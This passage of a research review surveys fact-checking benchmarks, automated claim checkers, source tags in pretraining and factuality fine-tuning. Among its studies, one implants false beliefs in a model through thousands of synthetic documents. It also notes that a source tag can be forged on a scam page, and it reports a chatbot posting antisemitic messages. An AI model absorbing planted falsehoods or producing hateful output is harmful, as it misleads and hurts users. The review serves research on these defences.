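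The FEVER dataset, from 2018, does not depend on fact-checkers' choices. People altered sentences from Wikipedia to produce 185,445 claims, then labelled each one "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The false claims were made up deliberately, so they may not resemble the mistakes people make by accident.

FEVER-style labels also assume that Wikipedia is consistent. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, tested this on FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER. They estimate that other parts of Wikipedia contradict 7.3% of the claims that FEVEROUS labels "supported". In one case, an article says that a French nobleman received a title in 1515, but a table elsewhere dates the title's creation 23 years earlier, so the label depends on which page the annotator read.

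### Automated checkers

FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues in 2023, established the usual procedure for checking long answers. It splits a biography into short facts and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 155 words and 34.7 facts, and Wikipedia supported 58% of the facts. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. Its overall score for a model was within two percentage points of the human score. The checker could still be wrong about many individual claims, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score.

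SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google and by default ran five searches for each claim. It also dropped claims that seemed irrelevant to the question, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) cites evidence that this step removed many claims worth checking. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims.

Zhao and colleagues compared FActScore and SAFE with their own method, which checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search if that fails. Three people with full internet access had labelled 786 facts from biographies. FActScore matched their majority verdict 70% of the time, SAFE 84% and the new method 89%. SAFE cost 49 cents and took nearly 29 minutes per answer, while the new method cost 7 cents and took about 7 minutes. More searching did not help, and Zhao and colleagues think the extra results sometimes distracted the model.

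Newer systems also try to share searches between related claims. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained small models to group claims about the same subject, search only when unsure and reuse what they find. The table gives their results on a set of answers that people had labelled:

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims it accepts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
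| SAFE (2024) | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore (2024) | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore (2025) | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |
| EAVer, 8 billion parameters | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |

Macro-F1 averages a checker's F1 scores on supported and unsupported claims. Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Before its training, the same small model accepted 89.7% of them, which suggests that language models tend to accept claims by default.

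Checking is easier when someone supplies the evidence. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard tests checkers on 29,320 claims, each paired with a document. In November 2026, *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reported a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, level with the best published system. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing would score 50%. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they froze it before the test and released its verdict on every claim.

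GauntletScore checks each claim with two models from different companies and usually a third. It counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. It kept 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. It improved most over its component models on long news articles with summaries that were mostly right, where checking each sentence separately often exposed a single wrong detail. On another dataset it was too strict and rejected fair paraphrases.

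Accuracy is lower when a system has to find its own evidence. Chen, He and Li turned the published guidelines of the news agency AFP into instructions for language-model agents. Their system, SkillCheck, chose the correct label from AVeriTeC's four for 69–77% of claims, depending on the model. On a different set of claims, searching the open web, it was right 47–63% of the time. It cost 0.4 cents per claim with the small model GPT-4o-mini and 7 cents with GPT-4o, excluding search fees.

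### The base-rate problem

Most of these tests contain far more false or unsupported claims than a typical encyclopedia or textbook. This matters because a checker's flags become less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose 2% of the claims in a corpus are false, and a checker correctly classifies 90% of the true claims and 90% of the false ones. Among 1,000 claims, 20 are false, and the checker flags 18 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 true claims. Of the 116 flagged claims, only 18, or about 16%, are false.

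In general, if a share $\pi$ of claims is false, and the checker catches a share $s$ of the false claims and keeps a share $k$ of the true ones, then

$$P(\text{false}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-k)}$$

The next table applies this formula to the 90% checker and to one with GauntletScore's average rates, treating "unsupported" as "false":

| Share of claims that are false | Flags that are right, 90% checker | Flags that are right, GauntletScore's rates |
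|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16% | 8% |
| 10% | 50% | 32% |
| 22% (as on the leaderboard) | 72% | 55% |
| 50% | 90% | 81% |

Deleting whole documents makes the problem worse. Suppose a page has 50 true claims, and the checker has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The chance that it flags none is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A rule that removes any page with a flagged claim would therefore remove nearly every long page.

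A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If another checker with 90% accuracy independently reviewed the 116 flagged claims, it would again flag about 16 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones, so 62% of the remaining flags would be right. Language models often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

Semnani and colleagues used a language-model agent to check 700 random Wikipedia facts for contradictions elsewhere in the encyclopedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed 23. About half of its flags were right, even though only 3.3% of the facts had a confirmed contradiction, because it wrongly flagged only about 3% of the others. People still had to review the flags, and the agent may have missed some contradictions.

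A checker's flags are also more likely to be right on subjects with more errors. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated how many documents in public training corpora support disputed medical claims. In the Dolma corpus, this was 31% of the documents that discuss vaccines and autism, about 46,000 in all. If 31% of the claims in a collection were false, about 80% of the flags from a checker with 90% accuracy would be right. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to check topics like this than to sample the whole web.

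### The cost of checking a trillion tokens

No one has published the cost of checking every claim in a large corpus, but recent prices allow a rough estimate. The biographies that Min and colleagues studied had about one claim for every four or five words. Much web text has fewer claims per word, so this estimate assumes one claim for every 20 tokens, or 50 billion claims in a trillion tokens.

| Step | Assumption | Cost |
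|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A model at GPT-4o-mini's prices reads the corpus once and writes 15 tokens per claim | $0.6 million |
| Searching | One search per claim at 2.5 cents | $1.25 billion |
| Judging | A cheap model reads 500 tokens per claim at $0.042 per million | $1.1 million |

The search price comes from *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that an agent's check of one article could cost more than 20 cents, about two-thirds of it for searches. The judging price comes from *PremiseCheck* (2026), which gives it for Jev, a model that scores 78.7% on the leaderboard where GauntletScore scored 79.5%.

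Searching therefore accounts for nearly all the cost. In EAVer's training examples, one search served about six claims, which would reduce the search bill to about $210 million. A developer could save much more by searching its own copy of the web and checking repeated claims only once. But many corpora contain more than ten trillion tokens, which would raise the cost.

Having people check all 50 billion claims at the rate Min and colleagues paid, about 12 cents per claim, would cost nearly $6 billion. If 2% of the claims were false, a checker that is 90% accurate would flag 5.8 billion, and having people review only those would still cost about $700 million. At their current pace, the world's professional fact-checkers would need more than 450,000 years to check all 50 billion claims.

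### Claims without a fixed label

A checker that compares an old article with current sources will mark many accurate reports as false, such as one from 1889 that gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 300 metres. It would be better to check whether the claim was true when its author wrote it, but web pages often have no reliable date.

Other claims are true but misleading. An advertisement may say that 80% of patients recovered after taking a drug but omit that 79% recovered without it. A checker that splits the text into separate facts will find support for the 80% figure and pass it. AVeriTeC has a cherry-picking label for such cases, but a system must look for what the text leaves out to apply the label.

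For contested questions, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, the right label is often "unsettled." But a checker that gave every disputed claim this label would wrongly apply it to the claim that vaccines cause autism. The label has to depend on the quality of the evidence, not just on whether people disagree.

Nobody can label a prediction true or false until its date arrives, although a checker can confirm that someone made it. Value judgements, such as the one about the Eiffel Tower's beauty, never get a factual verdict. Outside benchmark tests, GauntletScore lists opinions and forecasts without scoring them. This seems sensible, but a program must first recognise which statements are opinions or forecasts. Many sentences, such as "The government wasted $2 billion on the bridge", combine a fact with a judgement.

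### Correcting text instead of deleting it

Deleting a page because it has one wrong date wastes everything else on it. A model could correct the date and leave the rest, but the difficulty is knowing what to change. Writing the corrected pages would be cheap, since a trillion tokens of output would cost about $600,000 at GPT-4o-mini's prices.

In June 2025, Elon Musk announced an ambitious version of this idea. He wrote on X that his company xAI would use the next version of its model, Grok, to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain too much "garbage". He also asked X users to suggest politically incorrect but true "divisive facts" for Grok's training. Critics worried that the rewritten text would reflect Musk's opinions.

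In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed a change to Grok's instructions, but Musk also blamed the training data and promised that a later model would use a more selective corpus. In October, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with about 885,000 articles written by Grok or adapted from Wikipedia. Grokipedia shows that a model can rewrite reference material on a large scale. To find out whether training on such text makes a model more accurate, xAI would have to train one model on the original text and another on the rewritten version, then compare their errors.

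Another objection, this one of principle, is that the process is circular. The model that corrects the corpus learned from it, mistakes included. Suppose seventy pages give a painter's birthplace as Lyon and thirty correctly give it as Geneva. If the model learned the majority answer and changes the other thirty pages to match, the next model will train on a hundred pages that all give Lyon, which makes the mistake more convincing and removes the evidence against it.

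*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) examines 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei. Most concerned a single word or number, such as "per barrel" instead of "per gallon" or "two tons" instead of "20 thousand tons". The researchers planted similar errors in other articles and asked models to find them without looking anything up. GPT-5.4 reached an F1 score of only 52%. Many such errors are plausible, so a model can't detect them from general knowledge.

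The main reply to the objection is that a model doesn't have to rely on its training. It can consult a birth register, a company's accounts or the original study, which may contradict what it learned. It can also detect that two pages conflict even if it has no prior information about which is right. In a small study by Semnani and colleagues, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time when they used a language-model agent.

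A human editor can also reject bad suggestions. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (2025), Tilman Bayer describes asking ChatGPT 5 to find a mistake in each day's featured article for a month. It found at least one valid error in 28 of 31 articles. Bayer confirmed 38 of the 56 errors it suggested, but an automatic rewriter would have made the other 18 changes too.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) had models write biographies, removed the claims that failed a check, joined the rest together and trained the models on the result. In one model, 69.5% of claims in new biographies were correct when the filter compared claims with Wikipedia, and 76.6% when it used signals from the model's internal activity. But the text chosen by the internal filter was less accurate. It probably helped because it trained the model to state information it had already learned.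 The internal filter was also trained on labels based on Wikipedia, so the process still depended on outside evidence.

Outside evidence is also limited, because much of what a search returns is more web text that may have copied the same mistake. A rewriter that consults only such pages is again just counting how many sources agree. It needs sources closer to the event, and for many claims none are online. A cautious rewriter would leave those claims alone. When it corrects a claim, it could keep the original sentence and record the new evidence and its date, so that someone could reverse the change if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

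## Marking the source in the training text

Developers can keep a doubtful page as it is, instead of deleting or correcting it, and put a source tag before it, such as the page's web address, a quality score or a special token. Web addresses are the easiest to add, because many public corpora already record where each page came from and nobody has to judge the page first. The model could then learn from the rest of the corpus which sources to give more weight.

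### One page with and without a tag

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, use a simple format. For an invented page about a painter, it would look like this:

| | What the model reads in training |
|---|---|
| Without a tag | The painter was born in Lyon in 1840. |
| With a tag | URL: en.wikipedia.org<br><br>The painter was born in Lyon in 1840. |

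The software calculates the loss only on the page's own words, so the model practises using the address but not predicting it.

A tag helps because the model no longer has to guess where a text came from. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write an untagged model's prediction as an average over the possible sources:

$$P(\text{next word}\mid\text{text})=\sum_s P(s\mid\text{text})\,P(\text{next word}\mid\text{text},s)$$

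Here $s$ is a source, and $P(s\mid\text{text})$ is how likely that source is, given the text so far. In the earlier example, where 90% of news articles and 40% of forum posts said Lyon, a model with no clue to the source gives Lyon a probability of 0.7. A news tag raises this to 0.9. The tag is no evidence that the news articles are right, so anyone who adds it to a question has to know already that they are.

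Most questions have no source tag, so a model needs some training on untagged text. When Gao and colleagues tagged every training page, the model averaged 50.3% on ten tests without tags, compared with 55.7% after ordinary training. They therefore drop the tags for the last 10% of training. Another approach is to leave the tag empty on a random 10% of the text throughout training.

In the ideal case, though, a model that has also learned from untagged pages again gives Lyon a probability of 0.7 when the question has no tag. Tags can make untagged answers more accurate only if they also change what the model stores or how much it relies on each source. There is some evidence of both, mostly from artificial data.

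### Useful facts among junk

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models from scratch on invented biographies, each with facts such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and estimated how much of this information the models stored. With no other text in the corpus, a model stored about one bit per parameter if it saw each biography 100 times, and about two bits if it saw each one 1,000 times.

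They then made these biographies one-eighth of the training text and filled the rest with junk. Training ran eight times longer, so the model still saw each useful biography 100 times, but it stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than it had after 100 exposures without junk. More repetition narrowed this gap slowly. The model still held three times less after 300 exposures and 1.3 times less after 1,000.

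Putting one special token before every useful biography cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. At 300 exposures, the model with the token matched the result for 100 exposures without junk. The model was given no explanation of the token. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that if each page begins with its domain name, a model can identify knowledge-rich web domains and learn more from them.

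But the junk was useless rather than false. It consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that a typical one appeared only once or twice, if at all. These biographies were junk because the model had almost no chance to use what it learned from them, not because they contradicted the useful ones. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, it did no harm.

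Repetition therefore distinguished the useful biographies from the rest. A website that repeated the same false claims hundreds of times would also have this feature, and a tag could help the model store those claims more efficiently.

### Learning which tag to believe

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested reliability more directly. They gave famous people random aliases and wrote "definitions" that linked each alias to a name. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so the model could not know from earlier training which one to trust. It had to find out by comparing the definitions with other text:

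| Stage of training | Tag | Definition | Other text about the alias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | xyz was a queen |
| First | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | abc lived in the UK |
| Second | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | None |
| Second | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | None |

In the first stage, definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the question-and-answer pairs about the same alias, and those with the unreliable tag never did. The second stage had only definitions of new aliases, so the tag was the only clue to whether they were true. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases, with no tag in the question.

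The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model made more use of the new definitions that carried the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions with different tags and aliases. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so it had memorised the unreliable ones too, but it was less likely to answer as if they were true.

This is the second way that tags could help with untagged questions, and the effect seems to arise during training. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to identify, from the model's internal activity as it answered a question, which tag the alias's definition had carried. They couldn't, which suggests that the model was not looking up the tag and discounting the claim at that point. The first stage may instead change the model so that learning a reliable-looking definition also shifts its answers to related questions.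 They found some support for this, but no conclusive explanation.

The model still learned some false information from the unreliable source, even though the same training text contradicted it. In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on questions about aliases with a false definition than on questions about aliases with no definition.

The effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. The task requires knowledge that small models may lack, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the UK. Larger models might be better at judging sources because they have more facts to check them against.

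One result doesn't fit the others, and the researchers could not explain it. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. When they combined the two stages into one, it did better with the reliable tag. The model probably learned to discount the unreliable tag, but it is less clear that it learned to give extra weight to the reliable one.

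The strength of the effect also depended on how consistent the sources were. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect. When the reliable tag was right 95% of the time and the unreliable one wrong 95% of the time, the model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones. Relying on the source is sensible when nothing else is known about a claim, but here the training data also included question-and-answer pairs that showed which definitions were wrong. A model could likewise absorb a respected publisher's rare mistakes even when other training data contradicts them.

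All of this work used artificial data, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues name as a limitation. Few real publishers are consistently right or consistently wrong 95% of the time on every subject, and many cover subjects where their claims can't be checked against any other page in the corpus.

### Web addresses in real pretraining

Several groups have added source tags to ordinary web text, mainly to make training more efficient. Gao and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. Adding web addresses to the text raised its average score on ten tests from 55.7% to 56.7%, the same as a model trained without them on 240 billion tokens.

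One of the ten tests was TruthfulQA, the collection of popular misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but ordinary training on 240 billion tokens also raised it, to 37.8%, so most of the gain could come from learning more in general and not from relying more on accurate sources. Some of it may also be chance, because the researchers trained each model only once.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) reports a larger saving with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a different corpus. With web addresses, 60 billion tokens of training gave the same average score as 100 billion tokens without them. The saving appeared only when each test question followed five worked examples. With no examples, the final average was 46.9% with addresses and 46.7% without. Leaving out the tags for the last tenth of training, as Gao and colleagues had done, did not improve the average.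 The different data and test software may explain why the results differ.

Quality scores from 3 to 5 did not help in that study, and neither did broad labels for topic and format. *Beyond URLs*, a second paper from the same laboratory, tried more detailed versions of both. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, report these averages on nine tests after 100 billion tokens:

| Placed before each document | Average score |
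|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Quality score with 3 levels | 46.6% |
| Quality score with about 25 levels | 47.3% |
| Topic and format, from 576 combinations | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, in a language model's own words | 47.3% |
| The same five meaningless tokens every time | 47.1% |

Training with the detailed quality score also reached the 100-billion-token result with 60 billion tokens, and training with the detailed topic labels reached it with 80 billion. Adding the detailed score to the web address brought no further benefit by the end of training. The quality score rates how educational a page is, so the result doesn't show what a score for accuracy would do.

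The tokens in the last row were identical on every page, so they carried no information about any of them, yet they produced almost half the gain of a full web address. Fan and colleagues found that the model paid different amounts of attention to these tokens on good and bad pages, so it may have used them to record its own estimate of quality. Either way, tags can improve a model even if it learns nothing from the tags' content, so the gains in the other rows may not come entirely from the information in their tags.

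At least one released model has since been trained on tagged text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model of that name, describes placing each document's content type, language, domain and source before its text. The source tag could let the model learn how accurate each source is, though none of the tags is itself a rating of accuracy.

Tags may be most useful where two pages disagree and both are right. *MAPLE* (2026) examines news text and questions whose correct answer depends on the country. Keeping the source information during pretraining gave a modest but consistent benefit beyond supplying it with the question. The paper suggests that publication dates could help in the same way with questions such as who is president. Dates would also help with outdated pages, which a plain true-or-false label handles badly.

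### Trust or better grouping

These gains might mean that models learn which websites to believe. They might also mean only that it's easier to learn from a mixed corpus when similar documents carry the same mark. Gao and colleagues compared several kinds of tag to find out what mattered:

| Tag | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Site's address | 56.7% |
| Address scrambled into a random string | 56.7% |
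| Short topic written by a language model | 56.6% |
| Only the ending, such as "org" | 56.2% |

Scrambled addresses worked as well as real ones, so the model didn't need to recognise a name like Wikipedia. It could still have learned how reliable each site was, as in the alias experiment with random tags, because a scrambled address still identifies one site. The topic labels are better evidence that tags help by grouping documents. "Technology leader biography" fits accurate and inaccurate pages equally well, yet it helped about as much as the address. Gao and colleagues conclude that the tags mainly serve to group documents, and they leave open whether the model also learns to favour the better groups.

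*Beyond URLs* splits the address into the site's name and the rest, which often describes the page's topic. The average was 47.2% with the site's name alone, 46.9% with the rest alone, and 47.7% with the full address. The site's name therefore seems to add something, but it can indicate style and subject as well as reliability.

Tags also change a model's answers when added to a question. Without worked examples, the model that Gao and colleagues trained with addresses scored 54.7% on a test of common sense, 60.9% when the question followed the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model may have treated the trivia site as more reliable, or it may have used the address only as a cue for what kind of text to write, since trivia sites are full of short questions with short answers. Even invented addresses that suited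 the test, such as one for a nonexistent quiz site, raised the average a little.

A clearer test of trust would compare sites that match in subject and style but differ in accuracy, using questions on which they disagree. The alias experiment does this, unlike general benchmarks, so it is the best evidence so far that models can learn to trust a tag. It provides little evidence of how often this happens with real websites.

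### Control tokens

A developer who already has a score for each passage can use it as the tag. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues did this with people's preferences, in a method that Castillo and colleagues describe as a starting point for their own. They used an automatic scorer to rate each segment of the pretraining text, then put a control token meaning "good" or "bad" before it. The model still learned from the bad segments, but as examples of what follows the bad token. When the model answers a user, the user's software supplies the good token. The method reduced undesirable text, even when prompts were designed to provoke it, and largely kept the model's other abilities.

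*Safety Pretraining* (2025) instead uses a single warning token. It inserts the token at random points in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe ones. When the model later writes an answer, a search procedure compares possible continuations and avoids those that the model predicts are likely to lead to the token.

Castillo and colleagues replaced the two tokens with 844 features that describe the content of the next passage, and supplied them through a separate input that the text cannot alter. This separation matters for source tags too, because if a tag is ordinary text, anyone can write "URL: en.wikipedia.org" at the top of a scam page, and a developer would have to remove such forgeries before training. The separate input made their three-billion-parameter model much harder to misdirect with hostile prompts, but this tested control of the model and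 did not measure whether its output was true.

The same methods could use a token for "probably false", and they would tolerate labeling mistakes better than deletion does. If only 2% of claims are false, most of the claims that a 90% accurate checker flags are true, so deleting them would remove mostly accurate text. Tagging them instead keeps all the text and separates a group that is 16% false from one that is 0.2% false. It is uncertain whether a model would make much use of such a tag, because most of the flagged claims would still be true and the alias experiment found weaker effects with less consistent tags.

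### Labelling the falsehood itself

None of these pretraining experiments tagged documents for accuracy and then measured truthfulness. The web addresses identify sites, the quality scores rate educational value, and the control tokens mark offensive or harmful text. Two fine-tuning experiments come closer, but the results of the first are discouraging.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied how to make a model believe something false. For each false claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 machine-written documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. In one version, every false document began with a warning that it was synthetic and existed to make language models believe something false.

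The warning reduced belief in the most absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. A longer warning that pointed out exactly which parts were false did no better. The model still learned the claims even though it could understand the warnings. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were not.

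The training loss probably explains this. A model that reads "bakers set the oven to" after a warning still has to predict "450°F", and the easiest way to do so may be to learn the claim in general. It would learn to limit the claim to documents with warnings only if that helped it predict other text. In the alias experiment, false definitions appeared alongside answers that contradicted them, so the tag helped with prediction. The false documents about cakes came with random web pages, few of which would mention oven temperatures. In a full pretraining corpus, accurate pages on the same subject might teach the model to limit the claim, but this experiment didn't test this.

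One change did prevent the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues turned the documents into conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. After this training, the model did not believe those facts when the instruction was absent. The researchers think the training affected how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document, without turning it into a conversation, worked only partly.

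They also tested whether the model had learned to trust real institutions. Replacing the invented experts in the documents with famous people and organisations made no clear difference to what the model believed, and neither did removing all names and affiliations. Consistency between the documents and direct repetition of the claim mattered much more. These results suggest that a prestigious name in the text has little effect by itself. They are compatible with the alias experiment, where the model had first seen each source's record.

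The second experiment tags answers instead of documents. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that could write a biography to a requested level of accuracy, such as 80% or 100%. They had Mistral 7B write biographies, then split these into separate facts and removed the ones the model was least confident about until Wikipedia supported the target share of the remaining facts. They then fine-tuned the model on the shortened biographies, each paired with a request for its target level.

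| Requested accuracy | Answers that reached it, request only | Answers that reached it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 23.6% |

Asking an ordinary model to be more accurate worked slightly worse than not asking. Training made the request somewhat effective, especially at the strictest level. The trained model met a 100% target more often than a 90% one, which is odd because any answer that meets the first also meets the second. It must have written differently for the two requests, perhaps by saying much less when asked for 100% accuracy. Even at that target, about three-quarters of its answers contained at least one claim that Wikipedia did not support.

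## Truth labels in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers train a model further on questions and answers, and each truth label applies to a single answer. This is far cheaper than labelling a corpus. Having people check every claim in a trillion tokens would cost nearly $6 billion. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made a model more accurate at writing short biographies with labels for only 2,960 of them. At about $4 each, people could have checked them all for roughly $12,000. A few thousand labels can be enough because they don't have to teach the model facts, only change what it states from what it has already learned.

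### Where the labels come from

The simplest label is a reference answer. Someone writes the correct answer to a question, and either the model trains on it directly or software checks whether the model's own answer matches it. Reference answers suit short factual questions, but a single one can't cover all the good ways to write a biography.

For longer answers, developers often ask people to rank several answers to the same prompt. Ranking is efficient because a rater who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT.

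A developer can also run an automated claim checker on each answer, or use the model's own confidence, which requires no outside evidence. Software estimates this confidence by asking the model the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree.

OpenAI published some of its instructions to InstructGPT's raters. The instructions define a truthful answer as one that contains accurate information and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should correct the false premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." For most tasks, OpenAI told raters to value truthfulness above helpfulness. But they should choose the less truthful answer if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice.

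Those instructions were for the final tests. For labelling the training data, OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first. The training comparisons were therefore only partly truth labels, since a rater who followed the training instructions could prefer a helpful answer with a mistake to an accurate but less useful one. InstructGPT still gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA questions more often than GPT-3 did.

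### Factuality fine-tuning step by step

Tian and colleagues ranked answers by accuracy alone:

1. Sample ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people from a model.
2. Use GPT-3.5 to split each biography into claims.
3. Score every claim and average the scores for each biography.
4. Pair up the biographies of the same person. In each pair, the one with the higher score is the preferred answer and the other is the rejected answer. Ten biographies give up to 45 pairs.
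5. Update the model so that preferred answers become more likely relative to rejected ones.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises this loss:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{R_{\text{preferred}}}{R_{\text{rejected}}}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the probability of an answer under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the original model. The function $\sigma$ again maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With $\beta = 0.1$, tripling the probability of the preferred answer and cutting the probability of the rejected answer to a third lowers the loss to 0.589.

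Tian and colleagues scored claims in two ways. One used FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The other used the model's confidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, a model answered it 20 times, and the score was the share of answers in the largest matching group.

Because of frequency matching, the confidence score can be high for a false claim. Suppose 70% of pages give a painter's birthplace as Lyon. The model will answer Lyon about 14 times in 20, for a score of 0.7, whether or not Lyon is correct. As the paper describes the score, a biography that gives Geneva would also get 0.7 for that claim, because the score is the share of answers in the largest group, even if the claim disagrees with them. So these labels steer a model towards subjects on which its training text agrees, but they can't settle a conflict in that text.

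A model may also abandon an answer it has given consistently. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. It fell less on facts where the model could also answer related questions, so a confidence label that covered those questions might be more reliable.

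Factuality fine-tuning gave the seven-billion-parameter model an error rate 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions than that of Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained on human comparisons. Only the Wikipedia labels both increased the number of correct claims and reduced the number of incorrect ones, though the confidence labels came close. But Tian and colleagues measured these results with FActScore, the checker that had also supplied the Wikipedia labels.

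### Accurate answers that increase invention

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that training a model only on correct answers can backfire. They first asked one of Google's PaLM 2 models each question many times, with different examples in the prompt. If the model never gave the correct answer, they classed the fact as unknown, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned the model on correct answers, with varying shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

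The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of them and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all:

| Facts in the training set | All test questions: stopped early → 50 passes | Questions the model had reliably answered before: stopped early → 50 passes |
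|---|---|---|
| Ones it sometimes got right | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| The natural mixture | 43.5% → 41.8% | 98.0% → 95.5% |
| Only unknown ones | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

In the last row, training only on correct answers left the model wrong on nearly half of the questions it had previously got right every time.

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a formula to all their runs:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

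Here $k$ is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, and $u$ is the same for unknown facts. If half the facts in a training set are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%, and a model that has learned both halves should score about 36.4%. Removing the unknown facts before training avoided most of the damage and had almost no downside.

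Every answer in these training sets was correct, so the harm came from what the model learned to do. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes two explanations from earlier research. A model may answer unfamiliar questions confidently because it learned to answer unfamiliar training examples that way. Learning a new fact can also make its answer more probable in unrelated contexts. PretrainRL's large gains don't contradict this, because its test covered the facts it had supplied in training.

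### Human-written and model-written training text

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* extends this result to long answers. Its researchers fine-tuned three models of about seven billion parameters on biographies, plot summaries or medical definitions. Some of the text came from Wikipedia and some from the models themselves. As in the results mentioned earlier, an external filter relied on Wikipedia and an internal one on the model's own activity. To stop length from affecting the comparison, the researchers kept the same number of claims per document in every condition. These are the shares of correct claims in new answers from Mistral 7B:

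| Training text | Biographies | Plots | Medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Human-written | 54.9% | 34.4% | 56.8% |
| Human-written, internal filter | 66.9% | 64.8% | 64.1% |
| Model-written, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 52.1% | 41.1% |
| Model-written, external filter | 69.5% | 67.5% | 60.9% |
| Model-written, internal filter | 76.6% | 70.9% | 68.8% |

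Human-written text was the most accurate, but model-written text gave better results under either filter. The likely reason is the one Gekhman and colleagues found, since Wikipedia contains many facts that a small model hasn't learned. The internal filter helped most with people and subjects that rarely appear on the web, which fits this explanation.

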